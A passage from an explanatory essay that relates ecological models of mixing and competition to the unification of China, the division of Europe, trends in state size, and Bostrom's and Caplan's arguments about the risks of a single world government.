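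The weak strain wins because it kills its victim slowly, which gives the victim time to wipe out the third strain, the only one that can harm the weak strain. In the fifth trial, a small patch of one strain happened to survive the first attack, and all three strains were still there after 30 days. Local competition can therefore preserve variety but doesn't guarantee it.

### How much mixing is too much?

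Kerr's team compared little mixing with a great deal. In *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock-paper-scissors games*, Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2008) looked for the level of mixing between these at which variety disappears. They simulated a square grid whose opposite edges are joined so that it has no border. Each site is empty or holds one individual of species A, B or C. The computer repeatedly picks an individual and one of the four neighbouring sites at random, and the individual may then do one of three things. It may kill a neighbour of the species it beats (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), which leaves that site empty. It may reproduce into the neighbouring site if that site is empty. Or it may move, by swapping places with the neighbour or stepping into the empty site.

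If individuals move at rate *ε* and the grid has *N* sites, their mobility is

*M* = 2*ε* ÷ *N*.

*M* is proportional to the share of the whole grid that an individual typically explores in a unit of time. When killing and reproduction each happen at a rate of 1, the critical value of *M* is (4.5 ± 0.5) × 10⁻⁴, or roughly one part in 2,200. All three species survive below this value, and two of them die out above it.

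Because *M* is calculated by dividing by *N*, the size of the world matters as much as the speed of movement. If individuals move at a rate of 5 on a grid of 100 by 100 sites, *M* is 10 ÷ 10,000, or 0.001, which is above the threshold. At the same rate on a grid of 200 by 200, *M* is 0.00025, and all three species survive. Faster transport on a planet of fixed size corresponds to raising *ε* while *N* stays the same.

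The threshold exists because of the patterns that the species form. At low mobility, these are rotating spirals in which each species pursues the one it beats. The width of the spirals grows with the square root of *M*, so quadrupling the mobility doubles the width. At the critical mobility, the spirals become too large for the grid, and a single species fills it. Reichenbach and colleagues ran between 500 and 2,000 simulations on grids of up to 200 by 200 sites. The change from almost certain survival to almost certain extinction was more abrupt on larger grids.

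The rules treat A, B and C alike, so each has a one in three chance of being the survivor. The species that survives had no advantage over the others, though someone who saw only the final grid might think it did. In Boulding's model of war, long reach favours the stronger side, but here mixing produces a single winner even though no side is stronger.

Each individual in this model fights only the four beside it, however high the mobility, but its neighbours keep changing. Mixing can thus turn local competition into global competition without any change in how far an individual can kill.

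Reichenbach and colleagues also calculated that the threshold for *E. coli* on a dish 10 centimetres wide, with ten generations a day, is about 500 square micrometres per second. The bacteria can explore more than 1,000 square micrometres per second in very soft agar, the jelly on which biologists grow them, and much less in firmer agar. An experimenter could therefore try to cross the threshold by using softer agar.

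Later models give different thresholds, and some have none. In *Modulating biodiversity through higher-order interactions and intraspecific competition in rock-paper-scissors dynamics*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) let members of the same species compete as well, at a rate that depends on the food nearby. All three species survived at mobilities of 0.00001 and 0.0001, but one took over at 0.001. Making competition more sensitive to food lowered the threshold.

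*Neutral species facilitate coexistence among cyclically competing species under birth and death* (Lu, She and colleagues, 2026) added natural deaths and a fourth species, which stays out of the cycle but takes up space and changes how fiercely the other three fight. When the fourth species reduced the fighting slightly, all three rivals survived at every mobility. When it reduced the fighting heavily, extinction was certain at mobilities between about 0.00002 and 0.001, but all three survived again at 0.01, so more mixing did not always make extinction more likely. Reichenbach and colleagues had expected their threshold to hold whatever the details of the model, but adding a neutral species and natural deaths can remove it.

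Mixing can also change what kind of competitor wins. Rulands, Jahn and Frey (2014), in *Specialization and Bet-Hedging in Heterogeneous Populations*, started with many genetic types. Some always played one of the three roles, while others switched between them at random. Fast mixing soon left a single type. If the winner of each fight immediately replaced the loser, fast mixing favoured generalists that played all three roles about equally often, while slow mixing favoured specialists. But if a death left an empty site that a neighbour later filled, specialists won at every level of mixing.

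### How predators escape the damage they do

In the rock-paper-scissors models, one species still thrives after mixing. In other models, mixing can destroy the winner too. In *Long-range interactions and evolutionary stability in a predator-prey system*, Rauch and Bar-Yam (2006) simulated predators whose rate of spread could evolve. Each site on their grid is empty, holds prey, or holds prey that predators are eating. Prey spread into neighbouring empty sites, and predators spread into neighbouring sites that hold prey. Predators eventually use up the prey on their site and die, leaving the site empty. Predators' offspring sometimes spread a little faster or slower than their parents did.

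Faster predators have an immediate advantage because they reach the remaining prey first. But when all links are local, a fast strain eventually eats all the prey around it and dies out, while slower strains survive in other parts of the grid. Restraint persists because unrestrained strains keep dying out this way, not because predators choose it. *Evolution in spatial predator-prey models and the "prudent predator"* (Goodnight, Rauch and colleagues, 2008) reviews research on this process.

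Long-range links let a fast strain avoid this fate by reaching fresh prey before its own patch runs out. Similarly, a fishing fleet that can sail to new bays can overfish one after another and go hungry only when all of them are empty. In the simulations, the fast strains replaced the slower ones everywhere, then died out after destroying most or all of the prey.

Rauch and Bar-Yam tested how many links this takes by redirecting a share *p* of the grid's links to randomly chosen sites. At *p* = 0 all links are local, and at *p* = 1 the population is fully mixed. They ran each simulation for up to 100,000 generations and looked for the critical share, above which predator and prey both survived to the end in fewer than half of the runs.

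| Chance per step that predators use up their prey | Slow-breeding prey | Medium | Fast-breeding prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.3 | Stable at any share |
| 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.25 |

The critical share ranges from one link in 10,000 to almost half of all links, and in one setting no amount of mixing causes a collapse. Mixing is most dangerous when prey recover slowly and predators exhaust them quickly. In a second version, only predators can travel far, and they land on a random site each time instead of using fixed links. The critical values are higher but follow the same pattern.

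Most of this variation depends on the size of the patches that form when all links are local. The critical share of long links is roughly inversely proportional to patch area to the power of 1.5, so if patches are four times as large, about an eighth as many long links will cause a collapse. A fast strain takes longer to exhaust a large patch and has more chances to spread beyond it. Small grids are unstable even without long links, because one fast strain can cover the whole grid before it runs out of prey. Adding long links has much the same effect as shrinking the grid, since they bring every patch within reach of a single outbreak.

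The collapse can come suddenly as mixing increases. With slow-breeding prey and a depletion chance of 0.2, the critical share of long links is 10 in every 10,000, so a system with 8 is stable and one with 16 is not. Rauch and Bar-Yam therefore warn against assuming that a system that has survived some mixing will survive more. But the predators' average rate of spread rises as links are added, so an observer who measured it might see a collapse coming even while both species were still alive.

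Experiments with T4, a virus that kills *E. coli*, support part of this account. Milder forms of the virus did best when it could move only between nearby populations of bacteria. When it could move anywhere, faster-killing forms took over, although they produced less virus overall because they destroyed their hosts so quickly.

### When mixing does less harm than separation

Full mixing kills some of Kerr's bacteria and, in most settings, all of Rauch and Bar-Yam's predators, so separation could only help. *Nearest-Neighbor Interactions, Habitat Fragmentation, and the Persistence of Host-Pathogen Systems* (Wodarz, Sun and colleagues, 2013) instead examined a host and a pathogen that can both persist when fully mixed. Restricting their interactions to nearest neighbours made extinction more likely.

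Wodarz and colleagues trace this to the size of the neighbourhood, meaning one individual and those next to it. Bad luck matters more in small groups. If each individual has a 50% chance of dying in a bad season, a group of five has a 1 in 32 chance of losing everyone, while a group of 5,000 has practically none. A population that interacts only locally behaves like many tiny populations, even if nothing physically divides its habitat. The result also holds for other pairs of enemies and victims, given certain assumptions.

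Isolation can also harm a population by reducing the variety within it, even when it preserves differences between populations. *Spatially structured eco-evolutionary dynamics in a host-pathogen interaction* combines field data on ribwort plantain, a common wild plant, with an infection trial and a simulation. Isolated populations of the plant lost diversity and became more vulnerable to a mildew. Some plants resist strains of the mildew that infect others, so a population with little variety is more likely to lack the defence it needs.

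Global competition doesn't always reduce variety either. *Diversification under Global Competition* (Kessler and Shnerb, 2026) models organisms that differ in one trait, such as root depth in plants. Offspring differ slightly from their parents. Individuals compete with others that have the same trait value, and all of them compete for a shared resource such as water. Competition for the shared resource limits the total population, but it reduces every type at the same rate and so favours none. Rare types have an advantage over common ones because they have fewer close rivals. The population therefore keeps spreading into new types, each rarer than the last, and no type ever takes over.

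The spread stops if types below a certain density can't reproduce. Any such threshold, however low, can limit the population's range of traits. The range is proportional to the threshold to the power of −2/3, so a threshold eight times lower allows a range four times as wide. Kessler and Shnerb also simulated separate individuals without a threshold. Clusters of similar types kept appearing and vanishing, but their overall range eventually levelled off. They measured diversity with the same calculation as the effective number of parties, and it rose roughly with the two-thirds power of the population scale.

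Competition can even make species diverge in their traits. Villa Martín, Hidalgo and colleagues (2018), in *Eco-evolutionary model of rapid phenotypic diversification in species-rich communities*, simulated 16 plant species in which individuals that resembled their neighbours were less likely to reproduce. Under strong competition, the species' traits had visibly diverged after about ten generations. However, plants in this model compete only with those nearby.

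Whether global competition removes variety therefore depends partly on whether competitors can harm particular rivals. Kerr's toxin producers kill one specific rival, which disappears when mixing exposes its whole population to them. In Kessler and Shnerb's model, no type can target another, and being different is an advantage, which is more true of restaurants than of search engines. The reproduction threshold resembles a firm's set-up cost, because in both cases newcomers fail if they have to be large from the start.

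### Do the results apply to societies?

Erwin Frey, one of the three physicists behind the mobility threshold, extended the idea to culture and economics in *Mobilität verhindert Biodiversität* (2007), LMU München's press release for the work's first publication. He compared mobility in ecosystems with television, which he considered the main reason dialects were disappearing. He also said that different local economic structures can coexist only while firms interact locally. In his view, the internet and globalisation had made almost all firms compete worldwide at once, and this was reducing them to a few large players.

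The press release gives no data on dialects or firms, and neither case clearly fits the model. Frey's threshold applies to rivals that beat one another in a cycle. Dialects don't do this, and firms do so only sometimes. When competitors have a strict ranking instead, there is no cycle for separation to preserve. The dominant competitor naturally excludes the rest, as Liao and colleagues note, though separation may delay this.

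Armies come closer to a cycle, since cavalry can ride down archers, archers can shoot pikemen from a distance, and pikemen can stop cavalry. But a state that loses to archers can train its own archers, whereas Kerr's sensitive bacteria could become resistant only through a chance mutation. A state with all three kinds of soldier is more like the generalists in Rulands and colleagues' model, which did well under fast mixing only when winners replaced losers directly.

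The grid models also leave out the loss of strength over distance. An individual that has crossed the whole grid fights as well as it did at home, so the loss-of-strength gradient is zero. This makes the models useful for studying mixing by itself, but it probably makes them understate how long weak societies could survive in a world with bad roads.

Lock-in follows from the rules of Frey's model because every individual needs a parent of its own species, so a species that has died out can't return. By contrast, people can found new firms to replace failed ones, and can use a failed rival's ideas to do it. Even bacteria don't always follow the model's rule. Kerr's team stopped its experiment after a week because sensitive cells were producing many new resistant mutants.

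The largest difference is that people can see a danger coming and change their behaviour. Rauch and Bar-Yam thought that growing global transport might cause large pandemics unless people limited either the transport or its effects. Bar-Yam returned to the subject in *Transition to extinction* (2016), after the Ebola epidemic of 2014. He writes that the disease devastated three West African countries but caused only a handful of cases outside the region, and suggests that this may be partly because many airlines stopped or reduced their flights there. He acknowledges that the model left out such responses, so it describes what will happen if people don't react quickly and well enough. He says that nobody knows how close the world is to the threshold.

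Unlike the modelled predators, people can also bargain to restrain one another. Fishing towns that share a sea can agree on quotas, inspect one another's boats and fine those that cheat. The radios and fast ships that let a fleet empty distant bays also help inspectors find it. But foresight can make overfishing worse. A captain who expects other fleets to empty the next bay has a reason to get there first, which could exhaust the fish sooner than if, like Rauch and Bar-Yam's predators, the fleets had no foresight.

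## What does the history of empires and divided state systems show?

History shows more directly than ecological models how longer reach affects states, although it offers few cases. The most useful comparison is between China and western Europe, two farming regions of similar size. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) reports that one authority ruled the land between the Mongolian steppe and the South China Sea for 1,008 of the years between AD 0 and 1800. Europe had 37 states in 600, 61 in 900 and 114 by 1300.

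Both counts depend on definitions. The European figures leave out many small principalities, and the Holy Roman Empire alone may have contained 1,000 of them. Ko and colleagues count 1,418 years of unified rule in China between 221 BC and 1911, while *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) gives 1,142, even though the two papers share two authors. Still, on any of these counts China was united for about half the time or more, and no state after Rome held a large part of Europe for more than a few decades.

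### A simulated history of Eurasia

The best-known explanation is geographical. Jared Diamond argued in 1997 that mountains, forests and jagged coasts kept Europe's states apart, while China's plains and rivers helped one state absorb the rest. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues tested this idea with a simulation that divides the world's land, apart from Antarctica, into 65,641 hexagons with a radius of 28 kilometres, about a day's walk. Every hexagon starts as an independent state in 1000 BC, and the simulation runs in five-year steps until AD 1500.

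At each step a hexagon may come into conflict with a neighbour, and fertile hexagons do so more often because they are worth more. If two different states hold the hexagons, they go to war. Each state's chance of winning is

own resources ÷ ((own resources + enemy's resources) × (1 + obstacles)).

A state's resources are the total potential harvest of its land. Rough ground, heat and cold increase the obstacles. The winner of a war takes only the disputed hexagon, but this land adds to its resources for the next war.

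Suppose one state has three times the resources of another. On flat ground in a mild climate, where the obstacle score is 0, the stronger state wins 75 per cent of wars. In rough mountains, where the score is 2, it wins 25 per cent, the weaker state wins about 8 per cent, and the other two-thirds of wars change nothing. Mountains therefore slow conquest, but the stronger state is still three times as likely to win as its enemy. The delay gives other states time to grow.

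In the model, wars across the sea are a tenth as likely as wars on land and can't span more than about 330 kilometres. A state can use only a third of the resources it holds overseas. Border hexagons may also secede, especially where the ground is rough or the state has a long frontier.

The researchers ran the simulation 30 times and measured unity by adding up the squares of each state's share of land. The inverse of this sum is the effective number of states. In China, the sum passed 0.5, equivalent to two equal states, around AD 500 and approached 1, a single state, by 1500. In Europe, it was still about 0.2 in 1500, equivalent to five equal states. The researchers then removed one feature after another.

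| What the researchers removed | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | China unites and Europe stays divided |
| Obstacles from heat and cold | China still unites faster, but Europe is less divided by 1500 |
| All obstacles from terrain, climate and sea | China unites first and Europe follows a few centuries later |
| Differences in farmland | Almost the same as when nothing is removed |
| All obstacles and differences in farmland | China and Europe unite at a similar pace |

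Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues conclude that topography is sufficient but not necessary to explain the contrast between China and Europe. It is sufficient because China still unites and Europe stays divided when all farmland is equally good. But topography isn't necessary, since even without its obstacles China unites sooner than Europe because it has a compact core of fertile land in the north.

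The most informative test of the effects of reach removes all obstacles, as if every army had perfect roads and ships. An empire from the east then conquers Europe. However, the chance of secession depends on the same obstacles, so removing them also stops any province from breaking away. The test therefore can't show how much of Europe's unification comes from easier conquest and how much from empires never losing conquered territory.

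The main version also lets a state use its full strength anywhere on its own landmass, so it leaves out the loss of strength with distance that Boulding described. When the researchers added the cost of moving resources to the fighting, China still united faster.

### Objections to the geographical explanation

The historian Philip Hoffman points out that China is more mountainous than Europe. More than 33 per cent of its traditional farming region lies above 1,000 metres, compared with about 6 per cent of Europe. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues reply that the position of mountains matters more than their number. The Alps and Pyrenees separate Europe's main population centres, whereas China's mountains lie mostly in the south and west and leave the northern plain open.

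China has also split along its own geographical barriers. *Geography and Chinese History*, from The Scholar's Stage, recounts that after the Han dynasty fell in the third century, mountains protected the kingdom of Shu in Sichuan and the Yangtze protected the kingdom of Wu. A geographical explanation therefore has to account for why China kept reuniting. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues tried to do this by starting some simulations from the map of AD 250, when Rome was intact and China was split into three, and adding random political crises. In these runs, Rome never re-formed if it collapsed, but China reunited after every collapse.

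Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, doubts that the simulated China unites for the right reason. *The Great Escape* (Turchin 2020) notes that in an earlier version of the model, only one of 49 unifications began near Xian, historically the most common starting point. Xian lies behind mountains near the northern steppe. Turchin thinks that pressure from the steppe's mounted archers forced farming societies to form large states, and that western Europe stayed divided because it was further from the steppe. The 2023 paper includes a version with the steppe and the fertile soils of the north-west, in which some unifications begin on the plain around Xian. This version is more realistic partly because it adds the steppe, which Turchin had called the decisive factor.

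The model also did badly at first outside Eurasia. It produced large states across sub-Saharan Africa, and empires in Argentina and the eastern United States instead of Mexico and Peru. The researchers corrected this by allowing for tropical disease, a later start in Africa, the slow spread of maize and the use of bird droppings as fertiliser in Peru. These changes are reasonable, but the researchers made them knowing where large states had formed, so the corrected maps are weak evidence for the model.

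Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out improvements in military technology, which Hoffman attributes to rivalry between states. Their simulation reproduces the contrast between China and Europe without these improvements, but as a result its armies march no faster in 1500 than in 1000 BC. It shows how states develop on easy and difficult ground, and we can only infer from this what happens when technology makes difficult ground easier to cross.

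### Threats from one side and from many

Ko and colleagues attribute the contrast to the direction of outside threats. China's main danger came from the steppe to the north, while Europe faced Vikings from the north, Arabs and later Turks from the south and south-east, and Magyars and Mongols from the east. Of seven major waves of nomadic invasion since the first century AD, China suffered six and Europe two.

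Their model treats a continent as a line, with enemies beyond one end or both. An army loses strength with the square of its distance from the capital, and its cost rises with the square of its strength. Suppose the line is one unit long and holding a frontier takes a strength of 4. If enemies threaten only one end, a ruler can place the capital there and pay 4 × 4 = 16. An empire with a revenue of 24 can afford this. If two states share that revenue equally, the one on the frontier has only 12 and can't defend itself.

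If there are enemies at both ends, an empire with its capital in the middle must be strong enough to hold frontiers half a unit away in each direction. Two states could instead place their capitals a quarter of a unit from their own frontiers.

| Strength lost at distance *t* | Cost of the empire's army | Total cost of the two states' armies |
|---|---|---|
| 16 × *t*² | 64 | 50 |
| 4 × *t*² | 25 | 36 |

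The two states are cheaper to defend than the empire when armies weaken quickly with distance, but more expensive when armies weaken slowly. Longer reach can therefore favour a single state even if no rival has become stronger than another. These figures leave out what the two states would spend guarding against each other. The full model includes this spending, which makes division more expensive.

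To test the theory, Ko and colleagues compared nomadic attacks with political unity in China over about 2,000 years. Each extra attack in a decade was associated with a 1.2 percentage point lower chance of unity at the time, but a 6.3 to 8.3 point higher chance in the long run. This fits their view that invasions first break states apart and then favour those large enough to resist. They couldn't repeat the test for Europe because they had counts of states there only once a century, so the half of the theory about threats from many sides rests on narrative history. For example, Charlemagne's empire declined while his successors fought Vikings, Magyars and Muslims on different fronts.

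The theory also can't explain why the number of European states kept rising after 1100, when outside threats had subsided. Ko and colleagues suggest that early division had allowed independent cities and a powerful Catholic Church to develop, and that these then obstructed any would-be emperor. In China, long periods of unity let successive dynasties perfect the examinations that trained loyal officials, and later periods of disunity were shorter.

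Unity can also extend a state's reach. China's main rivers run from west to east, so moving bulky goods between north and south was hard until its rulers built the 1,776-kilometre Grand Canal. Turchin argues that political unification made the canal possible, not the other way round. A correlation between good transport and large states therefore doesn't show that transport came first.

### Frequent wars or larger collapses

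Wars between settled states were more common in Europe, but the deadliest wars were in China. Ko and colleagues count two European wars and five Chinese wars before 1750 with more than five million deaths each. They call all such figures "highly speculative" and rely only on their order of magnitude. Most of the victims died of disease or hunger rather than in battle. The worst Chinese wars involved the collapse or near collapse of an empire, such as the Mongol conquest and the fall of the Ming dynasty.

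Population records suggest the same pattern. Between 1223 and 1292, the period of the Mongol invasions, China's population fell by about 30 million, to 75 million. Europe's only continent-wide population collapse after the fall of Rome was the Black Death. But a failing empire also stops counting its people properly. Official records show China's population falling from more than 50 million to 7 million after the Han dynasty, while a modern estimate puts the later figure at 23 million.

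Europeans paid for their division in taxes as well as wars.

| Tax revenue in 1750 | Grams of silver per person | Total, in tons of silver |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch Republic | 189 | 368 |
| England | 109 | 821 |
| European average | 58 | 403 |
| China | 12 | 2,633 |

China's government collected more than three times as much tax as England's, but about a ninth as much per person. Ko and colleagues argue that rival states must keep large armies against each other, and that these armies also protect more of the population from invaders. An empire without rivals spends only enough to prevent revolt, and cutting taxes may be cheaper than defending every province. Its people are better off in peacetime but more exposed when an enemy breaks through.

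Low taxes may also have been a sign of weakness. *The Size of Polities in Historical Political Economy* (Moriguchi and Sng, 2022) reports that China had about one ranked official for every 15,000 people in 1800, while sixteenth-century England had one royal official for every 4,000. An emperor who could not supervise distant tax collectors had good reason to keep taxes low. The Ming dynasty raised taxes to meet a threat from Manchuria and provoked the rebellions that brought it down.

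The evidence therefore suggests that division brought frequent wars and higher taxes, while unity brought longer peace broken by larger collapses. It is much weaker evidence that unity caused the collapses, because China faced a more dangerous enemy than Europe did and might have suffered just as badly from the Mongols if it had been divided. Even Ko and colleagues' model compares a united continent under severe attack with a divided one under milder attack.

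### The trade-off between size and disagreement

The economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore proposed a more general account of state size in 1997. As Moriguchi and Sng summarise it, a large state has a bigger home market and can share the cost of courts, currency and defence among more taxpayers. But its people are more likely to want different things, and one government can't satisfy them all.

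Suppose a state contains *n* towns. Each town pays 100 ÷ *n* towards a central government whose cost is the same whatever the state's size. It loses 300 ÷ *n* because tariffs restrict its trade with places outside the border, and it bears a cost of *n* from laws that suit other towns better. The total is

400 ÷ *n* + *n*,

which is lowest when *n* is 20. If free trade removes the cost of the tariffs, the total falls to 100 ÷ *n* + *n*, which is lowest when *n* is 10. A world of 1,000 towns would then do best with 100 states instead of 50.

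Alesina and Spolaore predicted that economic integration would increase the number of states. Cheaper transport can help armies conquer small states, but it can also help small states prosper by trading. Alesina and Spolaore also predicted that democracies would be smaller than autocracies, since an autocrat can ignore people who would rather govern themselves, and that majority voting would tend to produce too many small states.

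Later research supports some of these predictions, but the theory has a serious gap because it assumes that all states end up the same size. Alesina and Spolaore made this assumption to keep the mathematics manageable. In reality, China has about 130,000 times as many people as Tuvalu, and such differences would be hard to explain if every state faced the same trade-off.

Large states also have trouble finding out what is happening within their borders. Two Qing emperors, Qianlong and Jiaqing, invited their subjects to report corrupt officials directly to the throne. Each soon changed his mind because he couldn't deal with so many complaints or check whether they were true. Japan, with fewer people and a more compact territory, ran a similar system fairly well in the eighteenth century. Individual petitions led to fire brigades and a hospital for the poor. Faster communication and record-keeping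 should reduce this problem, but they wouldn't make people want the same laws.

### Did political division help Europe innovate?

Many historians believe that Europe's division helped it to industrialise first. Diamond argues that Europe had dozens or hundreds of competing centres of innovation, whereas one Chinese ruler could halt an innovation throughout the country. Rivalry also gave European governments a reason to adopt whatever worked for their neighbours. Turchin adds that rivalry forced rulers, nobles and commoners to cooperate, because states where they didn't cooperate disappeared. Poland-Lithuania lost this ability to cooperate, and its neighbours divided it up in the eighteenth century.

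China's own periods of division are some of the better evidence, because they allow a comparison within one region. Confucianism, Taoism and Legalism all developed before the first unification in 221 BC, when several states were competing. Turchin also cites the historian Kenneth Chase, who found that gunpowder weapons developed quickly while China was divided and stagnated under unified rule. But rulers need weapons more urgently in war than in peace, so this example doesn't show that division also promoted steam engines or medicine.

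According to Moriguchi and Sng, leading Chinese philosophers who lived through that early division, including Confucius, Mozi and Laozi, agreed that political unity would bring order and save lives, though they disagreed about almost everything else. Any gains from rivalry between states have to be weighed against the wars that came with it.

Critics make the more basic objection that the first industrialisation is a single case. Besides being divided, Europe had accessible coal in England, a shorter voyage to the Americas, unusually late marriage and the after-effects of the Black Death. Turchin accepts that division was decisive, but warns that Europe has countless unique features and that studying Europe alone cannot show which of them mattered. He also doubts that sharing power within states, as opposed to competition between them, contributed much.

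Division alone was clearly not enough for a region to industrialise early. Southeast Asia did not, although it is even more divided than Europe in Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues' simulations, as it usually was in reality. They think Europe's states may have had an advantage in being medium-sized rather than tiny and fragile. A state may need to be large enough to support universities, workshops and an army, but small enough to have rivals.

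Ko and colleagues conjecture that Europe benefited less from rivalry than from having no single government whose fall could ruin the whole continent. Before computers, much technical knowledge existed only in people's heads, so a fall in population could destroy it faster than growth had built it up. A large united population has more potential inventors, but China's repeated collapses may have kept interrupting their progress. The conjecture is difficult to test because few records show which skills people lost.

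### Have states grown as transport improved?

Over several thousand years, political power has become concentrated in fewer states. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that the world had several hundred thousand independent political units around 3,000 years ago, most of them villages, and projected that their decline would lead to a single world state within a few centuries. Rein Taagepera, who helped devise the effective number of parties, later applied the same formula to states. In *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (1997), he found that over 5,000 years the effective number had fallen from nearly a million to 24 by land area, and from about a thousand to 15 by population.

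The largest states grew in three bursts. Before about 600 BC the largest usually held between 0.3 and 1 per cent of the world's dry land. Over roughly the next two thousand years the record rose from 5 to 20 per cent, and after 1600 it reached about 25 per cent. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *More People, Fewer States*, connect the three phases with the speed of messages, carried first by runners, then by riders and finally by engineers' technology. They date the last phase from 1800, but Taagepera had found growth around 1600, which is too early for railways or the telegraph to explain, and ocean-going ships are a more likely cause.

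Larger empires did not last longer. In Taagepera's data, the median large state spent 130 years at more than half its greatest size, and this figure did not change over 5,000 years. Better communication may have helped rulers gain territory more than it helped them keep it.

The early counts are very uncertain. Taagepera measured the areas of states in historical atlases and had to assume that the blank spaces belonged to small independent groups. *More People, Fewer States* refers to tens of thousands of early tribes and states. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier effective number of nearly a million, because an effective number cannot exceed the actual number.

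He also treated the whole world as one system from the beginning. But empires in Peru and Mexico grew without competing with those in China or Rome. Much of the long decline therefore came from separate local contests that each produced larger winners.

If the trend continued at the same rate, it would eventually lead to a single world state, but the date depends heavily on the measure. Taagepera's 1997 calculation gave around the year 4000. In the newer book, *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* gives 3700 by area and 5000 by population, or 4600 when combined with estimates from the largest states. Taagepera and Nemčok stress that "projections are not predictions" and consider a world state highly unlikely much before 3000.

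### Why has the number of states risen since 1945?

The trend has recently reversed on some measures. According to *Population Density, and Connecting World and Top State Populations*, another chapter of the book, the most populous state's shares of the world's people and land have been falling since 1800, after rising for nearly 5,000 years. The United Nations had 60 members in 1950 and more than three times as many by 2000. Some new members, such as Japan, were old states, but most had emerged from the European colonial empires or the Soviet Union. Diamond, quoted in The Scholar's Stage, counted about 500 states in Europe in 1500, a low of 25 in the 1980s and nearly 40 by 1997.

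Many of the new states are tiny and add almost nothing to the sum of squared shares, but the breakup of a large empire reduces that sum considerably. At its height, the British Empire held about a fifth of the world's land, which alone adds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to the sum. Taagepera's effective number of 24 implies a sum of about 0.042 for all the states of the 1990s together. Decolonisation therefore substantially reduced the concentration of territory, during decades when aircraft, missiles and satellites were extending military reach further than ever.

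This counts against any simple rule that better transport produces fewer states. It doesn't prove that longer reach has stopped favouring large states, because fifty years is a short time in a 5,000-year trend with many reversals, and a state may gain influence abroad without annexing territory.

Conquest may also have become less profitable. McGuire (2002) argues in *Property Distribution and Configurations of Sovereign States* that a country stays independent if conquering it would cost more than any attacker can afford, or more than it is worth. As countries grow richer, they become more tempting to attack, but they can also pay for better defences. A rich attacker also loses more trade by going to war. Which effect is greater depends partly on whether military technology favours attack or defence.

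Alesina and Spolaore's theory suggests that open trade also helped, because a small country that can sell to the whole world doesn't need a large home market. This protection depends on markets staying open. If the tariffs return in the example of the towns, the best size for a state rises from 10 towns back to 20, and small states again have a reason to merge or accept a larger state's terms.

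## Why might worldwide power be more dangerous than local power?

No state has ever ruled the whole world, so every bad government in history has had neighbours. A local ruler faces rivals who may invade or grow richer, and subjects who may leave or learn from other countries that people can live differently. A worldwide ruler may face none of these pressures. The ruler's mistakes would then affect the whole world, with no outsider to correct them. If the regime could also suppress opposition at home, the mistakes might last indefinitely.

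Other countries can stop a local regime, as Vietnam did in Cambodia. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years, according to *Risks of stable totalitarianism* by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. Some Cambodians escaped across a border before Vietnam invaded and drove the regime from power. Vietnam acted for its own reasons and didn't install a democracy, but the mass killing stopped. If the Khmer Rouge had ruled the whole world, there would have been no other country to overthrow them or to flee to.

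A world government could put everyone under tyranny at once, although ruling more people doesn't by itself make a government more likely to be bad. Suppose any government has a 10 per cent chance of being a tyranny. If the world has 20 states with equal populations and independent chances of tyranny, two of them will be tyrannies on average, and a tenth of humanity will live under them. If the world has one state, the average is still a tenth, because there is a 10 per cent chance that everyone lives under tyranny. With 20 states, there is an 88 per cent chance of at least one tyranny, but almost no chance that all 20 are tyrannies at once.

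The argument therefore holds only if tyranny over everyone is more than 20 times as bad as tyranny over a twentieth of humanity. The reason to think so is that a worldwide tyranny would have no rivals, its subjects would have nowhere to flee, and there would be no outside societies to serve as examples. If only one state of 20 is a tyranny, the other 19 can take in its refugees and outlast it.

### Bostrom's singleton

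In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and it controls major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. It could be a superintelligent machine, a moral code that everyone followed and enforced, or a democratic world republic, which could contain as many independent people and groups as a liberal democracy does now.

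Bostrom sees large benefits in a good singleton, because it could solve problems that independent powers may not be able to. It could end arms races, which are expensive even when they don't lead to war. Europe's rival states, for example, taxed their people far more heavily than China did. A singleton could also stop a race to settle space from using up resources that everyone might have shared. And it could restrain competitors whose success ruins everyone, like the fast-spreading predators in Rauch and Bar-Yam's simulations, which ate all their prey.

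Another benefit of a singleton, according to Bostrom, is protection against a state or person that gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm everyone else. That state or person might itself become a singleton, but Bostrom argues that a singleton created in advance by agreement could share the gains more fairly than one that emerged from the technological race.

He warns, however, that under a singleton "all the eggs are in one basket". When a single state adopts a ruinous economic system, other states may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may emigrate, and inventions may reach it from abroad. None of these protections would exist under a bad singleton. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also argues that people harmed by a world government couldn't "vote with their feet".

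Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies within it. This would restore some of the lost protection, because a badly run province could learn from a well-run one. But the central government could end this arrangement whenever it liked, whereas a government with foreign rivals can't simply end their independence.

### How totalitarian regimes ended

The economist Bryan Caplan examined how much outside pressure matters in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He says totalitarian governments try to remake human nature and need terror on a huge scale because people don't want to change. He puts civilian deaths at about 20 million under the Soviets, 25 million under the Nazis and 65 million in Maoist China. The best he can say for these regimes is that they didn't last very long, and he asks whether that was due to their nature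 or to luck.

Only military defeat removed the Nazis, who faced no serious opposition at home. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and change came from their successors. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping in effect returned Chinese farming to private hands. Caplan thinks these systems changed because the new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth, rather than because the systems didn't work. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good.

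He thinks the main reason was that richer and happier societies existed next door. News of them leaked in, and senior officials were especially likely to see them in person, so the people who would produce the next leader lost faith in the system. A regime could shut itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it couldn't borrow ideas from abroad. It might eventually fall so far behind that foreign states could remove it at little risk to themselves.

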